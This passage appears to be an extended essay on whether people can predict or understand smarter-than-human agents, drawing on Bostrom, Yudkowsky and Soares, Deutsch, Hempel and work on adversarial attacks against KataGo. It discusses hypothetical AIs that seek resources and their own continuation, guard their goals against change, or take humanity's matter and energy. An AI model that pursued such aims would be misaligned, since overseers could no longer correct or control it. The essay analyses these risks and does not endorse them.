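Researchers have tried to apply the same kind of reasoning to agents that design other agents. An agent building a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will see, think or do, and Arbital calls reasoning about this problem Vingean reflection. The agent can't check the actions one at a time, so it needs a statement that covers all of them, such as

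for every action *a*, if the successor takes *a*, then *a* is safe.

Nobody has to know what the successor's actions are, because they appear only inside the "for every". Such a statement is hard to prove about the real world, because there is no list of legal moves and nobody has an exact definition of "safe".

Yampolskiy gives a better reason for worry in the same paper. He writes that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe. If the visitor knows only that his friend wants to get him to the airport on time, he can correctly predict that he'll get there, but he can't predict much else about the trip, such as whether his friend will jump the red lights.

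### Three grounds for predicting results

People therefore need some way to find out what a smarter agent wants. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave three grounds on which we might predict a superintelligent agent's motives.

One basis for predicting an agent's results is knowing how it was designed. If programmers succeed in giving an agent a particular goal, and the agent keeps it, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will be more resourceful the more intelligent it is. Deep Blue is an easy case because its programmers wrote the rules by which it scored positions. When programmers don't know what goal they have given an agent, we can't predict its results this way.

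Another basis for prediction is inheritance. A digital mind made by copying a human brain in detail might keep the original person's motives, at least until somebody changed the copy. Vinge's thimble of dye is a reason not to rely on this for long if the copy's mind keeps growing.

Bostrom's remaining ground for prediction is convergent instrumental reasons. Whatever an agent finally wants, it usually does better if it continues to exist, keeps its goals, and gets more resources, better technology and a better mind. We might therefore predict that it will seek these things even if we don't know what it wants them for. Yampolskiy quotes a similar point from Arbital about finding a giant alien machine. We could recognize its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for.

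This basis for prediction becomes more useful as the agent gets smarter, because a smarter agent is more likely to notice what would help it. But it gives only a rough idea of what the agent will do, and Bostrom warned that we might not have thought of some important instrumental reasons. It also applies only when the agent's plans can include getting the things that would help it. Deep Blue never tried to get more computers, because its options were all chess moves.

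We can also rule out some results. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. But it is hard to know which limits are real. People in the tenth century would have been bad at listing what people in the twentieth couldn't do, and in some domains we might not recognize a smarter agent's plan as good even if it told us the plan beforehand.

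Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to these ideas in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They think superintelligence is similar, and argue that almost any goal would give a superintelligent machine a use for the matter and energy that people need to live, and that it would be able to take them. They don't claim to know how it would defeat us. Nor do they claim to know what it would want, because companies train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals by hand, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting goals to be strange. Yudkowsky, who in 1998 had been confident that superintelligence would be good, was by 2025 confident that it would kill everyone.

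The ice cube shows that a result can be easy to predict even when the details behind it are hard to predict. But it isn't much evidence about superintelligence, because it's more like the pinball than like Kasparov. Physicists can predict the melting by averaging over the motions of water molecules, which have no goals. To predict what an agent will achieve, we need to know about its goals and abilities.

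A reader can therefore accept everything in this section about Deep Blue and still reject the book's forecast. She might think that training gives AI systems goals that leave room for people, or doubt that a superintelligence would be as far ahead of all humanity as Deep Blue is of a beginner. Even experts misjudged the gap between Deep Blue and Kasparov.

### The Go program that lost to a bad player

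Go poses a more serious problem for predicting results. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays better than any human. Someone who knew only that KataGo was superhuman and trying to win would expect it to beat a player who loses to human amateurs.

Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) disproved this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy. The training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program then won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo had ten million search steps for each move, far more than usual.

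The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It wins against KataGo in one unusual way, by letting KataGo's stones form a large ring around a small group of its own stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo plays as though the ring were safe until it is too late, and loses the whole ring at once.

People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot an enormous head start of nine stones.

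According to Arbital, an efficient agent never makes a mistake that you can predict. KataGo isn't efficient in this sense, because anyone who knows about the ring can predict its mistake. It can still make thousands of moves that Pelrine couldn't have foreseen. So an agent can be better than us at a game, and unpredictable on most moves, while having a weakness that lets us beat it.

KataGo, however, is a narrow program that doesn't learn between games. A person who lost the same way three times would start to worry about rings, and a generally intelligent machine presumably would too. The attackers could also practice against a fixed copy for as long as they liked. They might have failed against an opponent that learned from its defeats, or one they could face only once.

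But repairing the weakness has been hard even for people who know about it. Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defenses. KataGo's developers had added positions containing the trick to its training, but a newly trained attacker beat that version 91% of the time. The researchers then trained a defender and an attacker against each other in repeated rounds, and a new attacker beat the final defender 81% of the time. They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, which lost 78% of its games to an attacker. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. The defenses stopped some known attacks, but each failed against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

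KataGo earned its reputation against opponents who were trying to play good Go. The reputation was accurate for those opponents, but it didn't show how KataGo would do against one that was trying something else. An AI system guarding a computer network could also fail against an unfamiliar kind of opponent, and so could a superintelligence trying to get past human defenses. It would be rash to count on a weakness that nobody has found yet, but it would also be wrong to assume that the smarter side always wins.

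### What we need to know about the agent

The visitor's prediction that he'll reach the airport depends on his friend's goal and competence. The visitor can learn about both from the friend's past behavior, without knowing how the friend finds his way.

Past behavior can mislead an observer about an agent's goal. Suppose a taxi driver has taken a hundred passengers to the airport and they all caught their flights. He may want his passengers to travel, or he may only want the fare. Either goal explains all hundred trips. If he hears on the radio that all flights are canceled, he will turn around if he cares about the passenger, but may carry on if he cares only about the fare. To predict the result in new circumstances, we have to know which goal the agent has, and we may not be able to infer that from a long record in familiar circumstances.

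The forecast also can't be more detailed than the goal. The beginner knows that the chess program will try to checkmate her, so she can predict that she'll lose, but she can't predict which pieces will be left on the board, because the program keeps or sacrifices pieces only as a means of winning. If an agent's goal doesn't include something that people value, they can't tell from the goal alone whether that thing will survive. They also have to work out whether it would be useful to the agent or in its way.

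The agent has to be better at this particular task, by a wide enough margin, than whoever is trying to stop it. The beginner can be confident about all of this because strong chess programs have beaten players like her for decades, and she won't soon invent the equivalent of the ring. A superhuman agent acting in the wider world for the first time would have no such record, so people would have to judge its goals and competence from how its makers built it and how it had behaved in tests.

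## Deutsch's claim that nothing explicable is beyond human understanding

People who have no record of a superhuman agent's behavior could still ask it what it was doing. That would help only if they could understand the answer, and Deutsch thinks they always eventually could. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, beings that can create and understand any explanation that any mind could understand.

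Deutsch thinks that no explanation is closed to us for good. He doesn't think that anyone can understand anything quickly, or that people understand everything now or ever will. Nat Eliason, in his page of extracts from *The Beginning of Infinity*, quotes Deutsch as writing that we are only scratching the surface and will never be doing anything else.

Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for what it explains. The Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone, who had to spend part of every year in the underworld while her mother grieved. A different goddess with a different grievance would have explained winter equally well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and you can't change much of that without ruining the explanation. It also correctly implies that Australia has winter in July.

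Deutsch gives several arguments for his claim about people. They are worth keeping apart, because one of them may fail while another holds.

### A limit with no reason behind it

*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, includes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, there might be "aspects of reality that are beyond the capacity of our brains". Deutsch replies that if "capacity" means speed and memory, people can make up the shortfall with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it means a limit that no machine could overcome, he argues, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural. He considers belief in a realm that only superhumans can explain no better than belief in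 the myth of Persephone.

Deutsch objects that nothing constrains such a belief. Someone who thinks that only superhumans can understand earthquakes could think the same about cancer or the price of tin, and no observation would count against him. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, an interview with the writer Sam Harris (2016), Deutsch made a similar point about limits on what people can achieve. He said that asking how we know that no undiscovered law of nature sets such a limit is a little like asking how we know that the Earth didn't begin 6,000 years ago, a theory that no evidence could distinguish from one with a start 7,000 years ago.

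Deutsch's argument is a good answer to somebody who says only that there may be things we can't grasp, but it's weaker against somebody who offers a reason. There is nothing supernatural about a chimpanzee's trouble understanding quantum theory, and we can say roughly what the chimpanzee lacks. A superhuman mind might be able to say what we lack. The world would then be explicable, but not to us. Deutsch moves too quickly from "explicable" to "explicable to us", and he needs a reason to think that we aren't in the chimpanzee's position.

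He also argues more generally that any change to the physical world is either impossible, because the laws of nature forbid it, or achievable by someone with the right knowledge. He calls this the momentous dichotomy. If a change could not be achieved even with complete knowledge, that would be a regularity in nature, and some law would explain it. Harris offered a counterexample in which two surgeons are on an island with a friend who has appendicitis, and everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese. The surgeons know how to remove an appendix, but they can't do it there. Deutsch replied that the laws of physics forbid people in that place at that time from performing the operation, just as they forbid us from reaching the nearest star within a year.

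That reply saves the dichotomy that everything is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable, but we still have to find out which. Under those laws, it might be impossible for a brain like ours to get into the state that understanding a superhuman mind requires. It might also be impossible for us to understand such a mind by a given deadline, even if we could understand it eventually.

### Why there would be only one jump

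Deutsch argues that we aren't like the chimpanzee by appealing to what he calls the jump to universality, in which a gradually improving system suddenly becomes able to do everything of a certain kind.

One of Deutsch's examples is the writing of numbers. In Roman numerals each symbol stands for a fixed amount, and the largest of the usual symbols is M, for a thousand, so writing a million takes a thousand M's. A scribe can invent a new symbol for a million, but then he needs a thousand of those for a billion. However many symbols he adds, he has to repeat the largest one to write much larger numbers. The modern system can represent every whole number with only ten digits, because a digit's value depends on its place.

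No system can do better than that, except in convenience. Binary numerals use only two digits, so a million takes twenty of them instead of seven, but every number with a decimal form has a binary form too. A new notation might be shorter or quicker to read, but it wouldn't represent any whole numbers that ours can't.

Deutsch thinks that minds made a jump of this kind when humans became able to explain things. His answer to Vinge's goldfish comparison is that humans have made this jump and goldfish have not, but there is no second jump that would put other minds beyond our understanding. In Vinge's terms, Deutsch's view allows for weak superhumanity but not strong superhumanity.

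The comparison with numerals makes the idea clear but doesn't prove it. Mathematicians can prove that decimal notation covers all the whole numbers because they know exactly what the whole numbers are. Nobody has a list of all the explanations to check against the human mind. People have explained a great deal that their ancestors never needed to know, but that doesn't show that they can explain everything. A reader objected in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* that if there is something no human can think of, then no human can think of it.

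Deutsch is fairly cautious here, calling it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He admits that there might be other levels of universality in between and only "tentatively" assumes that there aren't.

Deutsch also has to explain why people made the same few tools for nearly all of prehistory if they already had universal minds. He answers in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), that thinking was at first useful mainly for copying other people. To copy a man making a fire, you have to guess what he is trying to do and why he cuts a groove in the wood. Otherwise you may also copy irrelevant actions, such as his cough. So even faithful imitation requires the ability to guess at explanations and reject wrong ones. Deutsch thinks early societies then used this ability to train children so thoroughly in the old ways that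 they couldn't even consider new ones.

Deutsch gave the same answer when Harris asked him to imagine that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ over 100, and that all the survivors' descendants had IQs of 100. Harris supposed that nobody would ever have thought of a computer, and that a whole domain of facts would have been closed to humanity. Deutsch said that this nightmare had really happened, for almost all of human existence, and that culture had caused it.

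If Deutsch is right, a long failure to understand something is weak evidence that people can't understand it, just as the five-year-old's failure to understand calculus was weak evidence that she never could. But his answer also makes his claim very hard to test, because he can attribute any failure to missing knowledge or a bad culture.

### Pencils, computers and implants

A universal mind might still be too slow or too forgetful to understand some explanations. Deutsch answers this objection with Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads but can with a pencil.

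Deutsch bases this claim on computational universality. Harris had suggested that a superintelligent alien might be no more able to teach us what it knows than Deutsch would be to teach a chicken quantum computation. Deutsch replied that there is only one way of processing information, so every brain and computer in the universe has the same repertoire, apart from differences in speed and memory. The chicken, he said, has too little memory and doesn't know how to learn a language. He guessed that a chimpanzee's brain was big enough to hold that knowledge, and that surgeons with fine enough tools could in principle turn a chimpanzee into a person, though he thought doing so would be very immoral. If the alien's explanation took up a terabyte and a human brain could hold only a tenth of that, he said, people could enlarge their brains with implants.

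In *Possible Minds*, Deutsch argues that human brains can think anything that an AGI can, because any universal computer can emulate any other. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general abilities of a human mind.) This conclusion requires more than the ability to emulate, since a person who worked through an alien's thoughts on paper might understand as little as the child did when she subtracted her odd numbers.

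A defender of Deutsch in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replied to an objection like this by pointing out that Deutsch doesn't treat computing and explaining as the same thing. On this reading, which is fair to the book, his answer to Rees deals with speed and memory, then dismisses any other limit as an appeal to the supernatural. But this means that computers and pencils can't help him with the hardest case, in which a person has all the paper and time she wants and still doesn't understand. His only arguments for that case are the jump to universality and the charge of supernaturalism.

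The implants also bring Deutsch's position closer to Vinge's than it sounds. Vinge thought a superhuman world would be unintelligible to people as they are, though not to people who amplified their own minds. Deutsch accepts that some explanations may be too big for a brain as it is, and recommends amplifying it. They differ over who the amplified person would be. Vinge compared that being to an ocean with a thimble of dye in it, while Deutsch expects a person with a better memory. One of Deutsch's readers took a position between them. He thought his future self could come to understand anything with enough added to his brain, but couldn't come back and explain it all to his present self.

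### An AI would be a person

Deutsch concludes that an AGI would be a universal explainer like us, and therefore a person. He thinks it should have a person's rights, and he compares creating one to raising a child. He told Harris that creative programs will be able to design better programs, but that these won't be qualitatively different from us. He said they will differ from us in knowledge, speed and memory, and that the technology that improves their hardware will eventually improve ours.

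Harris thought speed might be enough to cause trouble. Teenagers who thought a million times faster than their parents would get through about 20,000 years of scheming in a week. Deutsch answered that before they were 20,000 years ahead they would be one year ahead, and would then want to take us along. Slower versions of the technology would also have come earlier, and people could have used them on their own brains. In a talk to the Oxford Transhumanists, he gave a similar reason for not expecting the Singularity to come as a shock. He said that by the time our phones get a new update every second, technology will have sped up our thinking in proportion.

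At Harris's speed, though, the teenagers would be one year ahead after 32 seconds, which leaves little time to arrange an implant. Harris also asked what would happen if a superhuman AI were easier to build than a connection between an AI and a brain. Deutsch found this implausible but was willing to suppose it for the sake of argument. Computational universality doesn't answer Harris's question, because it has nothing to do with the order in which people invent things.

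Deutsch doesn't count just any clever program as a person. He writes that programmers have improved chess programs by restricting them more and more to promising moves, whereas a thinking being has to be free to consider anything. In the essay *Creative blocks*, he argues that nobody can specify what distinguishes human brains from all other physical systems the way programmers specify everything else a program does.

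In 2011 he applied this to chatbots. He wrote that even if they became much better at imitating people, that wouldn't be a path to AI, because a program can get better at pretending to think without coming any closer to thinking. Deutsch's alternative test, included in Eliason's extracts, is to ask who created the knowledge in the program's output. If the program repeats a joke that a programmer wrote, the joke is evidence of the programmer's wit, but if the program made it up, the program was thinking. The words may be the same in both cases, so a judge has to know how the program works.

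*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a forum essay by an admirer of Deutsch, extends this to large language models. It argues that persons invent explanations that weren't in any past data, whereas language models remix the text they learned from.

By Deutsch's own test, it is harder than it looks to show that language models don't think. Nobody writes a model's answers in advance, and learning from other people's words doesn't rule out thinking, since every physicist has done it. If a model produced a sound proof of something nobody had proved, a skeptic would have to show that the knowledge in it came from elsewhere, perhaps from the training text, since the programmers would be an unlikely source. The skeptic might also say that a proof isn't yet an explanation, or that a program can create one explanation without being able to create them all. But instead of just calling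 the proof a "remix", he would have to examine it and how the program found it.

### Minsky's aliens

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that we could converse with intelligent aliens, if they were willing, because they would think much as we do. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. To manage these resources, the aliens would need some notion of things, causes and goals. They would have to break hard problems into easier ones and remember what had worked before.

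Minsky also thought that the simplest useful ideas have no close rivals, which he called the sparseness principle. He and his student Daniel Bobrow tried to examine all possible computer programs, starting with the simplest. They didn't get far, because the number of programs grows so quickly. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most of the rest got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky inferred that any mind searching among simple processes would find our way of counting long before it found another.

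It is also very hard to make a small change to arithmetic. Suppose the aliens treated 139 and 145 as the same number. Their difference, 6, would have to equal zero, so 4 + 5 would equal 3, and an alien who put four sheep in a field with five others would count three. Minsky concluded that anything resembling arithmetic either is arithmetic or is unthinkably complicated, so we could expect to agree with aliens about numbers.

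Minsky argues that the aliens already have many of our ideas. Deutsch doesn't need them to have any, because he thinks we could learn theirs however strange they were. Minsky's claim is more modest, and it has the advantage that his experiment could have produced evidence against it, since the programs might have found ten different ways to count. But a few thousand tiny programs are a small sample, and counting is very different from anything a superhuman mind might want to tell us.

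Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He expected sparseness to fail at some point, because complicated things have all kinds of variations. In the essay, he also considered the objection that aliens might have evolved so far beyond us that we can't make sense of their concerns. He granted that we might be unable to communicate with them, but hoped that they would at least still keep track of the space and time they used, and that we could talk about that. This is a much weaker claim than Deutsch's and is easier to believe.

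### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch doesn't extend his optimism about understanding to foresight. *The Unknowable Future*, by the blogger noah, explains Deutsch's distinction between prediction, which draws a conclusion from a good explanation, and prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. An astronomer who announces next year's eclipse is making a prediction. The physicist Albert Michelson was prophesying in 1894 when he said that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws and that new discoveries were extremely unlikely to replace them. Physicists developed relativity and quantum mechanics soon afterwards.

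The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Deutsch concludes that if new knowledge is going to affect the course of events, we can't even give the probabilities. He contrasts this with Russian roulette, where a player with one bullet in six chambers knows the two possible outcomes and his one-in-six chance of being shot. Nobody can list the possible outcomes for the future of civilization.

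New knowledge can also make ordinary objects unpredictable. Deutsch asked Harris to think of a bottle of champagne that astronomers are saving for the day they discover alien life. A physicist could measure the pressure in the bottle and the condition of the cork and still have no idea when the cork will come out, because that depends mostly on whether there is life on another planet.

Deutsch agrees with Vinge that we can't foresee a world with superhuman minds in it, but he thinks we can't foresee a world without them either. Fourmilab's (2011) review of the book treated the human jump to universality as a singularity in its own right, because nobody can now predict the fate of the Earth or the galaxy from a model that leaves people out. Deutsch disagrees with Vinge about whether superhuman minds could explain their world to us once it existed.

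He also thinks that prophecy is biased toward pessimism, because people can often foresee a problem before anyone has the knowledge to solve it. Thomas Malthus, for example, compared the growth of population with the growth of food production and foresaw misery, but he couldn't account for agricultural discoveries that nobody had made yet.

A critic of Deutsch's Oxford talk asked how anyone could know in which direction a forecast of the unknowable would be wrong. The question is fair, since in 1900 nobody could foresee either antibiotics or the hydrogen bomb. Deutsch accepts that new problems will keep arising. He is optimistic in the sense that he thinks the right knowledge would solve them, but he told Harris that nothing guarantees that we'll find it in time or that civilization will survive.

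### "Kasparov will beat me"

The same critic also raised an objection familiar from alignment writers. You can know that a good chess program will win without being able to predict its moves, so it might also be possible to forecast what an AGI will do to us, whatever new ideas it has along the way.

A supporter of Deutsch replied that this had nothing to do with prophecy. He said he could predict that Kasparov would beat him because he understood something about how each of them played, and asked, "So what?" His opponents thought this conceded the argument, because he could predict the result without knowing any of the new ideas Kasparov would have during the game. They said we might similarly know that an AGI would destroy us, or save us, without knowing how.

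The supporter answered that chess programs don't create knowledge in Deutsch's sense. Human players do, but only a little, in a very limited area, and he agreed that people can predict that much. A writer can predict that she'll finish her book before she has worked out the whole plot. One opponent pointed out that writers sometimes don't finish, and then offered a better example of his own. He was confident that Brandon Sanderson's next fantasy novel would be good and would sell well, though he couldn't have written it. The supporter said this worked because everyone knows what sort of thing a novelist does, and that the less we know about how something works, the less we can predict about it. When his opponent supposed that an AI might decide that human existence got in the way of its goals, he asked why it would. (They also argued about how good the supporter was at chess. By his own account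 he was rather good.)

The critics were right that new knowledge doesn't always make forecasts impossible. We can forecast that Kasparov will win a chess game because his new ideas can't change what counts as checkmate, and because he has won so many games before. An AGI's new ideas might change what it could do, how anyone could oppose it, and even what it wanted. Anyone who forecasts that it will destroy or save us needs an explanation that covers all of these possible changes, and the fact that it would be smarter than us isn't enough.

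### Aims that change

An AGI might come to want something else, which is a particular problem for forecasts that start from its goal. Deutsch considers goals to be ideas like any others, so a person can criticize and replace them. He writes that an AGI could learn to win at chess but could also choose not to. In the middle of a game, it might play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. The beginner could no longer be sure of losing to such an opponent, because it might be trying to arrange its pawns in a pretty pattern instead of checkmating her.

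Harris brought up Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the world into paper clips because its final goal is to make them. Deutsch said that this assumes morality is a hierarchy with a foundation that can never change, and that knowledge can't exist in that form. People are born with certain desires and aversions and begin improving on them at once. For example, they have an inborn fear of heights, but some come to enjoy jumping out of airplanes.

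The fact that people can change their aims doesn't show that a machine must be able to change its own to outthink us. Deutsch argues that forcing a mind's creativity into a single channel makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. That may often be true of fanatics, but a machine might be free to question everything except its final goal. It would also have a reason to leave that goal alone, just as a mother would refuse a pill that would make her stop caring about her children, even if she knew she'd be perfectly content afterwards.

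Deutsch admits that people could build something like the paper-clip machine. He told Harris that our culture has ways of stopping anyone who tried, but that they aren't perfect. When Harris asked him to separate two of his claims, Deutsch agreed that it must be possible in principle for us to understand a superintelligence, whereas AGIs turning out decently is only an outcome available to us "if we play our cards right".

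If an AGI's aims can change, both reassuring and alarming forecasts about it become less certain. A programmer can be sure that her chess program will never move a rook diagonally, but according to Deutsch, she can't prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think, short of running it. She might still be able to limit what it can do. We have no such proof for children either, and Deutsch proposes that we treat AGIs similarly, bringing them up as members of a decent society and expecting to correct mistakes as they appear. Parents have about eighteen years to do this, whereas the teenagers Harris imagined would get through eighteen years of thinking in less than ten minutes.

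## Whether understanding afterwards requires predictability beforehand

Deutsch thinks people could understand a superhuman mind even though they couldn't have foreseen its ideas. The leading philosophical theory of explanation in the 1950s seemed to rule this out, because it treated an explanation as a prediction made after the event. If that's right, we can't properly explain anything we could never have predicted, and an unpredictable agent would also be unintelligible.

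The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, illustrate the theory with a thermometer. If you plunge a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms up first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than the glass did. This explanation combines facts about the thermometer with general laws about how materials conduct heat and expand, and together they logically imply what happened:

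particular facts + general laws → the event.

Someone who knew the facts and the laws in advance could have used the same reasoning to predict the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanations and predictions have the same logical form, and that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless it "could have served as a basis for predicting" the event, a view called the symmetry thesis.

On this view, an explanation should show why one thing happened and not another. If the facts and laws left it open whether the mercury would drop, they wouldn't explain why it did. By this standard, many everyday explanations are incomplete. We might say that a car overturned because a tire burst at high speed, but plenty of cars with burst tires stay upright, so nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tire alone.

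Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) later split the thesis into two claims: that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He left the second claim open, and it looks doubtful. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside a child's cheeks, are an early sign of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but they don't explain it, because the virus causes both. The claim that matters for smarter agents is the first, that an explanation is adequate only if it would have let us predict what it explains.

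### Paresis and the dinosaurs

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked that claim in 1959. One of his examples was paresis, a late form of syphilis that affects the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, and most of them never do. If a patient has untreated syphilis, his doctor should predict that he won't develop paresis. If he does develop it, she will explain it by his syphilis, even though she couldn't have used the syphilis to predict it.

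Hempel replied that the syphilis doesn't explain the paresis. Only people with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but we don't explain why a man won first prize by pointing out that he had bought a ticket.

Who is right depends on what the patient's family want to know. If they ask why he has paresis when his brother, who never had syphilis, doesn't, syphilis is a good answer. If they ask why he has it when the patient in the next bed, who also had untreated syphilis, doesn't, the doctor has no answer, and she couldn't have predicted which of the two would develop it. Scriven was right that an explanation can be useful without making the event predictable, though Hempel was right that it leaves something unexplained.

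Scriven's other example was evolution. Biologists can explain how species arose, but they don't use evolutionary theory to predict new ones. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin raised a version of this objection, and Hempel answered it by distinguishing the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story includes the appearance and later extinction of the dinosaurs, but doesn't explain them. To explain the extinction, biologists would have to add many facts about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors to the theory. Anyone who had known those facts in time could have predicted the extinction, at least as something probable. Hempel thought people overestimated how much of the detail of evolution biologists had explained.

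Sometimes the event itself is our only evidence for part of its explanation. Suppose a man kills his unfaithful wife, and we explain it by his jealousy. His friends may have known he was jealous, but only the killing shows that he was jealous enough to kill. Hempel accepted that there are many such explanations and called them "self-evidencing". For example, most people exposed to strong ultraviolet light don't get skin cancer, and when someone does, we infer that they were unusually sensitive to it. But Hempel pointed out that his claim was conditional, so it requires only that we could have predicted the cancer if we had known about the sensitivity beforehand. Someone may yet invent a test for that sensitivity.

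The claim is conditional, so it is compatible with the view that we could understand a smarter agent afterwards. The chess beginner couldn't have predicted the bishop sacrifice, but her friend's explanation gives her an idea she lacked. With that idea during the game, she might have seen the move coming. Hempel's condition is about how much information an explanation contains, and it doesn't require that the person who understands the explanation could have come up with it.

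Even that condition seems too strict. Suppose the program had two winning moves and chose the bishop move only because it examined that move first. The friend could explain why the bishop move wins, but his explanation wouldn't have been enough to predict that the program would choose it over the other. Predicting that would also have required knowing the order of the program's search. The beginner can understand why the move wins without knowing that order.

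In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Douglas recounts that most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s, although a few still defended it. Suchting (1967) tried to reformulate it to avoid some of the criticisms. Douglas thinks the thesis failed because it required an explanation to predict the event it explains. In her view, a scientific explanation only has to help us predict something else that we can then check. Evolutionary theory does well by this standard. It predicts, for instance, that people digging up ancient fossils will never find human ones alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

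### Predicting the wheel

Deutsch relies on Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict new knowledge, which comes from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper was attacking the belief that history follows laws we can use to predict its course. He argued that because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods, nobody can predict the course of history.

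The difficult step is the claim about knowledge. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the argument, quotes Popper's reason that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Its example is someone in 1957 who has a clear idea of the internet and how it will work. That person would already have made the discovery, so he wouldn't be predicting a future one. As the online magazine Mises Wire explains, if we could predict what people will know in future, we would know it now.

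The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre turned this into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

Vinge's Principle has the same structure. To predict a stronger player's move, you have to find the move yourself, just as the man had to think of the wheel to predict it. But Vinge's Principle involves a weaker and a stronger mind, whereas Popper's argument needs only one mind. Popper claimed that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, could predict its own future results by scientific methods. If he was right, a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either,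 though it might foresee ours.

People may be able to predict what a new idea will achieve even when they can't predict the idea itself, as with a chess program's moves. In 1990 a mathematician could have predicted that somebody would prove Fermat's Last Theorem and stated exactly what the proof would establish, but he couldn't have written the proof that Andrew Wiles completed four years later.

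Neither Popper's argument nor Vinge's Principle shows that we couldn't understand an idea once somebody else had it. In MacIntyre's story, the listener has never heard of a wheel, and a minute later he knows what one is. Anyone who thinks we couldn't follow a smarter agent's ideas therefore needs a further reason to think we'd be less able to understand them than he was to understand the wheel.

### Finding and checking

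Some arithmetic problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. If you want to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, you could try dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2. The first that works is 83, the twenty-third prime. But if someone tells you that the answer is 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication.

The gap becomes enormous for larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but finding the primes from their product alone would take an ordinary computer far too long to be useful, even with the best published methods.

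Computer scientists describe this kind of gap using two classes of problem, P and NP. A problem is in P if some procedure solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. If *n* is 100, then *n*² is 10,000, whereas 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰, so a procedure that takes 2ⁿ steps soon becomes impractical as *n* grows. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, anyone shown the number 83 can check that the answer is yes.

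Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve a problem quickly doesn't need the proof. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP aren't in P, so that solving them is much harder than checking a solution, but nobody has proved it. The difficulty of factoring is a separate conjecture, and factoring might turn out to be easy even if P and NP are different. (A large enough quantum computer could do it quickly, using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994.)

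In his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers have asked which things are computable but paid too little attention to how long the computing takes. Time also matters in predicting smarter agents, because we can say that someone could predict a program's move "in principle" whether she would need ten minutes or 68,000 years.

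Some claims also have no known short proof. To prove that a chess move wins, you have to answer every possible reply, then every reply to your answers, and the full list might be too long for anyone to read. Computer scientists have a partial solution, the interactive proof, in which a weak checker asks a much stronger prover random questions that a liar would probably get wrong.

Suppose that a color-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows her the balls again and asks whether he swapped them. If they really are different colors, she can always tell. If they aren't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is

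(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million.

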